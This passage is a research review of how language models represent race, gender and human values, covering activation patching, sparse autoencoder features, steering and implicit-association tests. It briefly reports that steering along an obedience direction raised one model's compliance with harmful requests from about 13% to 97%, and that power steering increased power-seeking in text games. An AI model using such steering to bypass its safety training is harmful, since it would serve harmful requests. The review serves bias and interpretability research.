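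Their check for side effects is better suited to detecting changes in priorities than MMLU is. For each model, they estimated how much of the variation in credit ratings came from each of the other facts about an applicant, such as credit history or length of employment. Steering along gender changed these shares by at most 0.01 for the five most important facts, where 1 is all of the variation. Adding names to the prompt changed them by up to 0.07. So changing the models' representation of gender barely affected how they weighed the financial facts. The same check on the edited hiring models would show whether experience and education had kept their influence.

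### Depression risk

In medicine, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studied one model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, using *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. When asked to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, the model made 94% of them women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. Copying the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" into a single middle layer, at double strength or more, made every invented patient a man. Race was harder to change and seemed to be spread over more layers.

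An activation for the word "prostate", from a prompt about prostate cancer, worked just as well. It also worked on sentences about occupations that the model had completed with "she", such as one about why a nurse lost her job. After patching, the model wrote "he" in 25 of the 26 sentences. The activation for a disease can therefore contain a gender signal that the model also uses outside medicine.

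Ahsan and colleagues next took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, removed the words that revealed gender, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. Copying the activation for "Female" into the model produced 3.5 percentage points more yes answers than copying the one for "Male". In a similar test, "Black" produced 8.25 points more than "White", although the gap varied a lot across four phrasings of the question. Stating the patient's group in the prompt instead gave gaps of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race.

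These experiments show that the group representations affect the prediction, but not that the model values women or Black patients less. Ahsan and colleagues cite research in which doctors diagnosed depression more often in both groups, so the model may have learned a real difference in diagnosis rates. It's also unclear which group would benefit, since a patient whom the model flags as at risk might get treatment sooner, or a doctor might dismiss their physical symptoms as psychological. To measure a priority, researchers would have to ask the model which of two patients should get the next appointment with a psychiatrist, preferably when both have the same estimated risk.

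### A race feature and predictions of violence

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for race in sparse autoencoder features of two small Gemma-2 models. They trained a probe to predict from these features whether a hospital note was about a Black or a white patient. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to "African American", to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine, imprisonment and gunshot wounds.

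They then gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature raised the share of yes answers by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 points in the 9B model. They had instructed the models to begin with the patient's race. After steering, the 2B model nearly always described the patient as Black, and the 9B model did so 78% of the time, but neither model mentioned race in the reasons it gave. In one example, the model answered no before steering, saying that nothing in the note suggested a risk. After steering, it answered yes and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

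The size of the effect depends partly on the steering strength, which Ahsan and Wallace chose using separate notes to produce many yes answers without making the text much less fluent. Features for white patients changed the yes rate by at most 9 points, but they are a poor comparison for the "Black" features because they came from later layers. Ahsan and Wallace used later layers because the candidates they found in the middle layers also responded to phrases like "white blood cell".

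A more basic problem is that the result has two possible explanations. Strengthening the feature may lead the model to represent the patient as Black and then infer a risk of violence from a stereotype, in which case a group direction leads to an association. But a feature that also responds to gunshot wounds may represent violence directly, which would make the supposed group direction partly an association direction. The result is about prediction rather than priority in both cases, because the model does not decide what the patient should get.

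Another experiment by Ahsan and Wallace comes closer to measuring a priority. The models read about patients in pain, all of whom should receive medication, and decided whether to offer it. Compared with white patients who had the same condition, Black patients were slightly less likely to be offered medication by the 9B model and slightly more likely to be offered it by the 2B model. The differences were statistically significant but small, enough to change a 50% probability of offering medication to about 45% in the 9B model and 54% in the 2B model. If these differences reflect priorities, the two models have opposite ones, even though their race features respond to similar stereotypes.

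Ahsan and Wallace also tried to reduce bias by setting race features to zero. This worked fairly well when the models only had to invent patients. In the 2B model, the share of invented cocaine users who were Black fell from 88% to 46%, whereas an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%.

On more realistic tasks, the result was the reverse. The researchers asked the models about pain medication and the risk of three conditions, and set seven race features to zero in one model and nine in the other. The gap between Black and white patients didn't change in three of five tests and shrank only slightly in the other two. Prompting reduced the gap in four tests but overcorrected in the fifth. Editing five layers instead of one did not help. In the hiring study, edits had worked and prompts had been unreliable, but that study edited every layer and used directions computed from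 average activations instead of individual features.

Stating a different race changed these predictions, so race influenced them even though the ablation failed. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex notes, race may be spread across the model and mixed with medical concepts. If so, removing it more thoroughly could also remove information that the model needs.

### When a patient's group is relevant

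An employer rarely has a good reason to consider an applicant's race or gender, but a doctor sometimes has a good reason to consider a patient's. Only some patients can get prostate cancer or pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. In the hospital example, a patient who grew up in Bolivia is more likely than a Swiss one to have Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. If the edit meant to treat both patients equally leaves the model unable to represent where they come from, the model might overlook the disease, which would hurt the Bolivian patient.

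Ahsan and Wallace want to reduce the influence of race only where it is irrelevant. They warn that making predictions completely independent of race can make a model ignore relevant clinical features and so introduce new biases. Reducing the influence selectively is difficult because a single feature can be both useful and harmful. Their race feature responds both to high blood pressure in pregnancy, which is more common among Black patients, and to imprisonment.

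In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found a similar mixture in individual neurons of three other models. Some neurons that aligned with a race direction were linked to words for the group itself, others to countries, languages or surnames, and a few to slavery or colonialism. They also gave the models sentences from clinical notes that mentioned only a patient's language or country, and asked for the patient's race. Llama 3.1 8B classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing the activations of neurons linked to explicit racial terms corrected about 80% of these errors. Reversing those of neurons linked to countries and languages had less effect, even though the sentences mentioned only countries or languages.

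Hu and colleagues argue that bias arises when a model uses its representation of race where it shouldn't, and that the representation isn't a problem in itself. Their experiment can't test this for treatment decisions, because the models only had to identify race. But it suggests that researchers may be able to change one use of group information without removing the rest.

In the hospital example, that would mean letting nationality inform the diagnosis but not the choice between two patients with the same need and the same chance of recovery. An edit at every token and in every layer affects the diagnosis too. Researchers could instead let the model assess each patient without any edit, then remove the nationality direction only while it chooses who gets the bed. They would have to check that the diagnoses stay the same, that nationality no longer affects the choice between equally ill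 patients, and that the model still gives the bed to the sicker of two patients. The last check matters because an edit could make the choice independent of nationality by making it nearly random.

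## Stereotypes that remain after alignment training

After learning to predict text, most models go through *alignment training*, which teaches them to follow instructions and avoid harmful statements. An aligned model usually rejects a racial stereotype when asked whether it agrees, but it may still reproduce the stereotype in answer to a less direct question. Similarly, in the hiring experiments, a model could change its decision when only the candidate's race changed, yet never mention race in its reasons.

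### Explicit and implicit questions

Psychologists distinguish *explicit bias*, the attitudes that people report about a group, from *implicit bias*, the associations they make automatically. The Implicit Association Test measures implicit bias through reaction times. If someone sorts words faster when "flower" and "pleasant" share a key than when "flower" and "unpleasant" do, the test counts this as an association between flowers and pleasantness. Apsel and Jones (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that the two kinds of bias correlate only weakly in people. They also describe a long dispute about whether the test measures hidden prejudice or just which things a person has most often encountered together. In the second case, someone can have an association without endorsing it.

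For language models, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted the idea in 2025 as the *word-association test*. The prompt contains a list of words, for example half about careers and half about family, and two names, such as Ben and Julia. The model has to write one of the names after each word. The score is

score = p₁ + p₂ − 1

where p₁ is the share of career words that the model pairs with Ben and p₂ is the share of family words that it pairs with Julia. A fully stereotyped answer scores 1, a fully reversed one −1, and an even split 0.

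The test doesn't include the question of whether men are better suited to careers, so a model can score 1 and still reject that claim. But the names of the two measures can mislead. For models, "implicit" and "explicit" refer to ways of asking, not to automatic and deliberate thought, according to Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Straattaal is a Dutch street language with many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and English. Many models linked it to people with a migration background both in the word-association test and when asked directly, so the two measures sometimes agree. Perhaps alignment training does little to discourage remarks about who speaks Straattaal.

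For more sensitive stereotypes, models often show less bias on explicit tests than on indirect ones. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Bai's team found that models such as GPT-4 showed little bias on standard explicit tests but clear bias in word associations, and that larger models tended to show more of this bias. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compared questions that name a social group with questions that only hint at it. When the question didn't contain enough information for an answer, all eight open models gave more stereotyped answers if the group was only hinted at.

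### Llama 3 before and after alignment

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this gap. It compares the base version of Llama 3 70B, which was trained only to predict text, with the aligned version that Meta made from it. The two share their pretraining, so any difference between them comes from the later training.

The study used 9,232 prompts about three stereotypes, which link Black people to negative qualities, guilt and weapons. An implicit prompt gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told it to assign "black" to one and "white" to the other. The matching explicit prompt asked the model how much it agreed that one colour word is more related to "grenade" and the other to "walkman". Sun and colleagues closely matched the two types of prompt in length and wording, but one explicit template referred to "black people" and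 "white people", which makes it much clearer that the question is about race.

Alignment training moved the two measures in opposite directions. Agreement with the stereotypes fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the aligned one. In the implicit prompts, the share of answers that paired "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. (Sun and colleagues round the aligned model's results to "almost 0%" and "nearly 100%" in their introduction.)

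Both changes are real but easy to overinterpret. A base model has not been trained to answer questions, so its 49.6% may partly reflect arbitrary answers. The implicit prompts also offered no neutral option, and the researchers always took the model's most probable output, so a model that leaned only slightly towards "black–grenade" in every prompt would score 100%. The rise to 91.4% therefore shows that the association became more consistent, but not necessarily stronger.

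### Colour or race

Sun and colleagues concluded that the aligned model treated "black" and "white" in the original prompts as colours. When they replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the model's implicit score was only 38.5%. When they instead told the model to consider black and white purely as colours, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as with the original prompts.

To check this inside the model, they used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They recorded the activations for "black" and "white" in the association prompts and inserted them into a new prompt, which asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour. The score is the increase in the probability of "color" minus the increase in the probability of "race", so a positive score means that the insertion favoured the colour meaning. The table gives the average score over all layers from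 which they took activations.

| Model and type of prompt | "Black" and "white" | "Black" and "white", purely as colours | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, implicit | 0.188 | 0.189 | −0.345 |
| Aligned, explicit | 0.005 | 0.096 | −0.334 |
| Base, implicit | −0.022 | −0.022 | −0.038 |
| Base, explicit | −0.051 | −0.030 | −0.042 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous words in the implicit prompts read as colours almost exactly as strongly as words the prompt defined as colours. The two sets of results also had a correlation of 0.944 across the layers. Names clearly read as race. This is good evidence that the aligned model represents race when the prompt makes it obvious and mostly represents colour when the prompt is ambiguous.

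The comparison with the base model is weaker. Sun and colleagues interpret its near-zero scores as awareness of both meanings. But even names like DeShawn, which have no colour meaning to compete with race, moved its score only to −0.038, so the base model may simply be bad at answering the question about the placeholder.

In a second method, the researchers asked the models to describe their own activations in words. The aligned model produced about 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model on implicit prompts, and about 60% fewer on explicit prompts, where the researchers expect it to detect race. Since the aligned model writes the descriptions itself, part of the drop could come from a general tendency to avoid writing about race.

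The aligned 8B model agreed with the stereotypes in 61.1% of explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. Most of the internal evidence comes from the 8B model, which is a poor example of the gap that the evidence is supposed to explain because it usually doesn't reject the stereotypes when asked.

If the aligned model treats the words as colours, its answers may not show racial bias. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever produced it. That standard is reasonable for judging harm to readers but poor for finding an association direction, because a direction built from these prompts might link grenades to the colour black rather than to Black people.

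### Strengthening the representation of race

Sun and colleagues proposed that representing race activates the safeguards a model learned in alignment training, and that without this representation the safeguards don't block the stereotype. If so, making the model represent race should reduce the bias. They tested this in the aligned 8B model by recording the activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserting them into the implicit prompts.

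The implicit score fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The drop was largest for weapons (90% to 57.5%) and smallest for guilt (100% to 82.5%). Insertions in early layers worked best, and those after layer 18 of 32 did little or nothing. This fits the idea that the model resolves the meaning of an ambiguous word in its early layers, though a useful control would be to insert activations from a phrase about colour and see whether the score stays the same.

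They also fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The 431 training examples paired ambiguous sentences about black and white with responses about race. Training only the first 20 layers reduced the implicit score to 42.3%, and training only the last 12 reduced it to 58.7%. This fine-tuning produced the 54.9-point drop that the introduction attributes to inserting activations. Inserting activations produced a drop about half as large.

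The fine-tuning is also harder to interpret. One training response stated that Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently because of uneven enforcement and corporate bias. Examples like this teach a model about discrimination as well as about the meaning of "black". Some of the improvement may also come from responses that didn't answer the question, since any response that doesn't pair "black" with the negative word counts as unbiased. In a separate check on other questions, 17.4% of responses from the model with trained late layers gave no clear answer, compared with 3.7% for the model with trained early layers and 0.7% before training.

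### Separate answers, but perhaps one association

These results distinguish what a model agrees with from what it associates. After alignment training, most of the stereotype was gone from the 70B model's explicit answers but had grown stronger in the word-association test, so using only one of the tests would give a misleading picture of what training did. This resembles the difference between predicting an unequal verdict and recommending it, except that here both questions are about the same pairing of words.

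Sun and colleagues didn't build or compare separate directions for associations and commitments, so their results don't show that the model has one for each. A single association could produce the same pattern if the explicit question also triggers a learned tendency to disagree with statements about race. The link between "black" and "grenade" would then be present in both cases, but the tendency would hide it in the answer to the explicit question.

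The fine-tuning results give some support to this possibility. Training the early layers to represent race reduced the 8B model's explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5% and also reduced its implicit bias. Two completely independent mechanisms would probably not change together, although fine-tuning can change many things at once. To test this possibility, researchers could build one direction from the word pairings and another from agreement with the statements, then steer the model along each and measure the effect on both kinds of answer.

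Measures of a model's stated commitments and of its associations do not capture its priorities, because neither requires the model to decide who gets a job or a hospital bed. Even a perfect separation between the commitments and the associations would not show whom it favours.

### Why adding race and removing race can both reduce bias

Sun and colleagues reduced bias by strengthening models' representation of race, whereas Karvonen and Marks reduced racial gaps in hiring by removing a race direction. The choice of layers doesn't explain the conflict, because the hiring edit covered every layer, including the early ones where inserting a representation of race had reduced bias most. If models always needed an early representation of race to suppress bias, that edit should have widened the gaps.

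Ambiguity explains more of it. The résumés signalled race through names, and names already lead the aligned Llama model to represent race. The hiring models weren't missing the concept of race, so they didn't have the problem that Sun and colleagues were trying to fix.

The tasks also started from opposite biases, since the models favoured Black candidates in hiring but linked "black" to bad things in the word pairings. If representing someone as Black tends to move an aligned model's answers in that person's favour, removing race would close the hiring gap, and adding it would partly cancel the link between "black" and "grenade". The 38.5% score for names also fits this explanation because it is below the 50% that random pairing would give, though refusals could also have lowered it.

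This is only a hypothesis, and it combines results from different models. The courtroom audit by Cyberey and colleagues supports just half of it. Stating that a defendant was Black led to fewer convictions, but steering the model towards the "Black" end of a race direction led to more. A direct test would apply both edits to one model in both tasks. If the hypothesis is right, adding race should widen the hiring gap, and removing it should raise the score for names towards 50%.

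### Reasoning before the answer

If a model's explicit commitments can suppress an association, reasoning before answering should give them more opportunity to do so. Apsel and Jones ran the word-association test on 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs for each stereotype, model and condition. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
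|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Claude provides the clearest comparison because only its thinking mode was switched on or off. The OpenAI figures come from two different models, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. Llama's result provides little evidence about reasoning, because the model was prompted to think step by step but also not to include any additional text.

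The averages combine topics with very different scores. With reasoning, Claude's score for linking men to careers and women to family fell from 0.995 to 0.028, but its score for linking dark skin to negative words stayed at 0.998. Apsel and Jones suggest that the second test is ambiguous because it uses the words "light" and "dark", which have many meanings unrelated to people. This matches Sun and colleagues' finding for "black" and "white" that a model can only correct a stereotype it recognises as one.

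Reasoning didn't always bring scores closer to zero. For age, o3 scored 0.752, compared with 0.467 for GPT-4.1. Claude's score for body weight went from −0.131 to −0.719, meaning it linked thin people to negative words much more consistently. This shift lowers the average, so it appears as a reduction in bias even though the pairings became less even.

In a second experiment, Apsel and Jones used words with no connection to social groups. "Cause" is neutral but often appears near words like "damage", while "restore" often appears near words like "peace". Models without reasoning tended to match words like "cause" with negative terms and words like "restore" with positive ones, and reasoning made no significant difference. So reasoning doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. It more likely lets a model apply what it learned about social stereotypes in alignment training. *Could you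 be wrong* (2025) describes a simpler case, in which ChatGPT completed a word-association test and, when asked how it might be wrong, immediately pointed out the bias in its own pairings.

Mazeika had also reported that reasoning brought the exchange rates between lives closer to 1. Apsel and Jones tested only outputs, so they couldn't check whether the associations remained inside the models after reasoning.

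### From representation to output in four languages

A stereotype can be easy to detect in one part of a model but have most of its influence in another. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) looked for both parts in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their questions were in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish and covered six social categories, including age, disability and gender identity but not race.

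In one example, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the model must identify who was uncomfortable with the phone. Without further information, Llama picked the grandfather in every language except Turkish. When the text added that the grandson was struggling, Llama still picked the grandfather in Dutch.

The researchers attached either the correct answer or the stereotyped one to each question and trained linear probes to tell the two apart. The probes did best in the middle layers, with peak scores from 0.845 to 0.899 on a scale where 1 is perfect. To find where the information affects the answer, they used *attribution patching*, a fast approximation of activation patching:

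influence of a layer ≈ g · (h_clean − h_corrupted)

Here h_clean is the layer's activation for a prompt that should produce the correct answer, h_corrupted is the activation for one that should produce the stereotyped answer, and g is how quickly the model's preference for the correct answer changes as the activation changes. The influence peaked at the last layer in all three models. The two peaks were 36% of the model's depth apart in Qwen, 48% in Gemma and 53% in Llama.

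This is a useful warning against steering wherever a probe works best, but both peaks have other possible explanations. The probes used only questions whose text contradicted the stereotype, so every stereotyped answer was also false, and a probe could do well by detecting that an answer doesn't fit the text. Some late peak is also expected, because the last layer's activation directly determines the output. The result is compatible with the success of early insertions in Llama 3, since changing the meaning of "black" early on affects everything that later layers compute from it.

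Tumurchuluun and colleagues then removed individual sparse autoencoder features that responded more to the stereotyped answer. With one set of features for Llama, 62.5% of the removals reduced measured bias, and many of the rest increased it. On average, removing features increased disability bias with that set, reduced it with a set for Gemma, and had almost no effect with the other two. No feature in any of the four sets had a stable effect across social categories, and only 6–18% had a stable effect across languages. These results do not support a single "stereotype direction" that covers all groups, though a direction made of many features could still exist.

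### Impressions of the user

A model can also form associations about the person it is talking to. Deas and McKeown trained warmth and competence probes that recovered impressions the models didn't reliably report. With these probes, researchers can compare a model's impressions of a user with how it treats that user. Each of the three models wrote about 275,000 messages to train its probes, and human annotators generally agreed with the models about which messages sounded warmer or more competent.

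Deas and McKeown then applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations. A much larger Llama model rated the quality of each response from 1 to 9. Adjusted for the length of the message and the response, the odds of a higher rating were about 2.9 times as high when the warmth probe's output was 1 as when it was 0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 1.6 times in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.1 times in OLMo 2 7B. For the competence probe, the factors were about 2.5, 1.5 and 1.4.

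The same change in the competence probe's output also predicted 50–69% fewer hedging terms in the response, depending on the model. The results for warmth were mixed.

The probes also gave texts in African American Language much lower competence scores, and slightly lower warmth scores, than matched texts in mainstream American English. Together, these findings suggest that a user's dialect could lead a model to represent them as less competent and then to give them a worse or more hesitant answer. But Deas and McKeown tested these two links separately, and the link between represented competence and the model's answers is only a correlation.

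In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built an expertise direction from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and sentences by self-described beginners. They then intervened by steering three small models along this direction while the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job.

| Model | Hired, steered towards novice | Hired, no steering | Hired, steered towards expert |
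|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

A direction for a trait can therefore change a decision about a person. This is one of the closest links yet between an association and something like a priority. It is less clear whether race or gender normally acts through this direction. Fuentes and Mueller report in their abstract that both affect the model's representation of expertise, but in the caption to their main results they report no significant differences for either. Socioeconomic status had a clearer effect, and other differences appeared within particular occupations.

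Steering alone can't show whether a model normally uses a direction to make decisions. Steering Llama towards "novice" more than halved its hiring rate, but without steering, its decisions seemed to depend on attributes other than expertise, so it may hardly use the direction normally.

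## Directions for human values such as security and benevolence

A direction for a human value such as security or benevolence may not be a priority direction, because a model can represent a value without acting on it. Suppose a model is choosing which of two patients gets a hospital bed, and one patient's note mentions that she volunteers at a shelter. A benevolence direction might track whether the model recognises benevolence in the note, talks about kindness in its answer, or gives benevolence priority. Only the third would make it a priority direction, for example if the model gives the bed to the patient in more pain although the hospital's rules favour the other one.

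Researchers usually start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory, which identifies ten basic values and arranges them in a circle. Values that support each other, such as benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), are next to each other, while values that conflict, such as conformity and self-direction, are on opposite sides. If a model's value vectors capture what the values mean, they should have roughly the same arrangement, which researchers can test.

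### Building a value vector and steering with it

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, first asked GPT-4o for texts that express security and texts that don't. Of the 25 most frequent words in each set, 22 were missing from the other set's list. The security texts often used words like "digital" and "financial", so a direction built from them would have been partly about computers and money. Jin and colleagues then had GPT-4o write a counterpart to each security text, in which people act on the opposite value but the setting and sentence structure stay the same. This reduced the 22 unique words to 8, including "safe" and "secure".

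For each value, they trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of text apart. With weights w and a constant b, the probe's estimate that an activation h expresses the value is

P(h) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The value vector is v = w / |w|. Instead of a fixed dose, the method adds just enough of v to raise P(h) to a chosen level P₀:

ε = (sigmoid⁻¹(P₀) − w · h − b) / |w|

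It does this at every token, in every layer where the probe is more than about 90% accurate, except the last five, where steering made the text less fluent. A separate model first checks whether the user's question concerns values. Steering reduced a small Llama 2 model's average score on four MMLU subjects from 0.476 to 0.272 without this check, and to 0.455 with it.

In the test questions, the model had to choose whether to act on a value, for example whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more personal ones. Three human graders judged that 79–87% of the steered answers prioritised the intended value, compared with 30–43% when the model was prompted to play someone who holds that value. Steering worked about as well when the model was prompted to play someone who violates the value.

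So these vectors do more than detect a value in text. But the model was mostly giving advice, and the graders judged what its answers favoured. A model that recommends traditional holidays in writing might not give up anything for tradition when its choice has a consequence. Gemma's choices did have a consequence when Gilg and colleagues made it complete the task it chose.

### Opposed values with similar directions

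Jin and colleagues also compared the value vectors with each other in a middle layer of the Llama 2 model. Related values had similar directions, as the theory predicts. But some opposed values, such as security and self-direction, also had similar directions. They took this as a sign that the model understands some values differently than people do.

Two opposed values could also have similar vectors simply because of how the training texts are written. In every pair, the positive text affirms a value and the negative one goes against it, so all ten vectors may share a component for affirming a principle, or just for "good". To check, researchers can subtract the average of all the value vectors before comparing any two.

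Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, did this with a finer version of the theory that has 20 values. Their 26,000 examples each contain a question, an answer that supports a value, and an answer that is neutral about it. With 20 values on a circle, each step is 18 degrees, so the theory predicts a similarity of

T = cos(18° × k)

for two values that are k steps apart. This is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured cosines for all 190 pairs of values. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 9B before and after instruction tuning, a form of alignment training. The last column shows how much steering the untuned model raised the share of questions on which it picked the value-supporting answer over the neutral one.

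| Method | Match with the circle, before tuning | After tuning | Steering gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

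The first four steering methods start from differences between activations, and the last three from the answers the model should give. OPT, for example, adjusts a vector until the model assigns higher probability to the value-supporting answers. On this model it steered about as well as ODESteer, but its vectors showed almost none of the circular structure. Evidently, a vector can promote a value without being related to other values as expected. Steering success was less similar on Llama 3.1 8B, where the last three methods gained only 6 to 8 points, while three of the first four gained 18 to 20.

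The correlation also depends on the model. With difference in means, it was 0.13 for Gemma 3 1B, 0.20 for Falcon 7B, 0.32 for Mistral 7B and 0.41 for Gemma 3 12B. In the Qwen3.5 family it rose steadily from 0.25 at 0.8B to 0.46 at 9B, but the much larger Gemma 4 31B reached only 0.38. Small differences probably mean little, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.37 in the comparison of models but 0.50 in the comparison of methods, both times with difference in means.

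Even the best correlation, 0.51, leaves most of the variation unexplained. The published p-values also overstate its certainty, because they treat the 190 pairs as independent although they all come from only 20 vectors. Subtracting the average forces some vectors to point away from each other, so the evidence that the model represents a conflict is which pairs have negative cosines, not that some pairs do.

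A model could reproduce the circle of values from knowledge about people. Someone who argues for helping neighbours often argues for helping strangers too, and many arguments in the dataset express several values at once. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured examples with a single value, the correlations fell but remained significant, so shared examples probably don't explain the whole result. The model may still have learned only which values go together, which is closer to a social association than to a priority.

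### Intrinsic and prompted values

A model can express a value with or without being told to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) built separate vectors for the two cases. They had models answer each of 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations twice, once with no special instruction and once with a prompt such as "You value Stimulation". Another language model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. Within each set of answers, they took the difference in means between those that express the value and those that don't, which gave an *intrinsic* vector for the set without the instruction and a *prompted* vector for the set with it.

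The two vectors for a value overlapped but were not the same. To find out what each contributes, Han and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lies along the other, as in ablation, and steered with the remainder. The table gives the effect in a small Qwen model, averaged over ten values and five languages. In the questionnaire, which Schwartz developed for people, respondents rate how much a described person is like them. In the free-text version, another model rated the answers.

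| Vector | Change on questionnaire (6-point scale) | Change in free text (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the intrinsic part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept most of its effect without the intrinsic part, while the intrinsic vector lost most of its effect without the prompted part. In free text, both vectors lost about half their effect. The apparent advantage of the prompted remainder may therefore depend on the questionnaire format.

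Han and colleagues also calculated a *shared axis*, the single direction that best captures both vectors. The shared axes of the ten values roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle, but the axes for the difference between the vectors did not. Most of a value's meaning therefore seems to be in what the two vectors share.

Steering with the part unique to the intrinsic vectors produced more varied wording, while the part unique to the prompted vectors favoured stock terms such as "excellence" and "goal". The prompted vectors also contained a component that had little to do with any particular value. When Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from the matching prompted one, the ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476 with one another. Steering along the average difference made models more obedient. On one set of harmful requests, with prompts that encouraged compliance,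 it raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 13.3% to 97.2%.

Steering with a "benevolence" vector built from prompts may also make a model more likely to follow instructions, even harmful ones. If steering changes who gets the hospital bed, the model may have become more caring or may just be following the hospital's instructions more closely. Researchers could check by steering along the average difference alone.

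The other vector, called "intrinsic", comes from answers that express a value without being prompted to. It isn't necessarily a priority direction either, because an answer can express benevolence just because the user asked about volunteering. Han and colleagues also tested the vectors on dilemmas in which values conflict, but the judge decided which answer expressed the target value more strongly. A test with text-based games comes closer to measuring priorities because the model has to act. Steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both.

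### Detecting a value and producing it

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) compared directions for recognising a value with directions for expressing it. They used 1,255 questions about climate and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations. For each value, they trained a linear probe to detect whether a question involves it. They also computed a *contrast direction*, the average change in activations when a prompt tells the model to adopt a persona that emphasises the value.

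In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had a mean F1 of 0.78, where 1 means that a probe finds every true case and flags no others. This mean overstates the probes' performance because 91.4% of the questions involve accuracy. A probe that always answered yes would score about 0.96 for accuracy by the usual definition of F1, above the actual probe's 0.93. For the other three values, the probes did clearly better than always answering yes.

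For the four values, the cosines between the probe and the contrast direction were 0.09, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. Pan and colleagues say these are no higher than chance, but only 5% of random pairs exceeded 0.031, and the first cosine is well above that. Even so, the two directions for each value are nearly at right angles.

One likely reason is that they represent different events. The probe responds to a question that involves social justice, and the contrast direction to the model preparing to emphasise it. But two methods can also produce very different directions from the same texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that texts about security differ from other texts by 1 on the first coordinate of an activation and by 0.02 on the second. The noise is independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first coordinate and 0.02 on the second, so both coordinates are equally informative.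 The difference in means is (1, 0.02). The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance of the noise, which gives (1, 50). The cosine between the two is

(1 × 1 + 0.02 × 50) / (1.0002 × 50.01) ≈ 0.04

Both directions detect the same concept, but steering along the probe would change almost only the second coordinate. If later layers respond mainly to the first coordinate, the probe will detect the concept well but work poorly for steering.

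### Which directions changed the answers

Pan and colleagues describe their probes as causally inert, but their evidence for this is mixed. One causal test used persona prompts instead of steering. Each persona raised emphasis on its own value by an average of 2.2 points out of 10 and slightly lowered emphasis on the others. This shows that the prompts change how much each value is emphasized, but it doesn't show that the contrast directions do.

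Other tests did change activations. A judge compared steered and unsteered answers and decided which emphasized each value more. The score is the percentage of comparisons the steered answer won on the intended value, minus its average percentage on the other three values. Ties count as half a win.

| Direction | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| Contrast, uncorrected | 5.9 | 1.2 |
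| Contrast, corrected for overlap | 14.0 | 4.0 |

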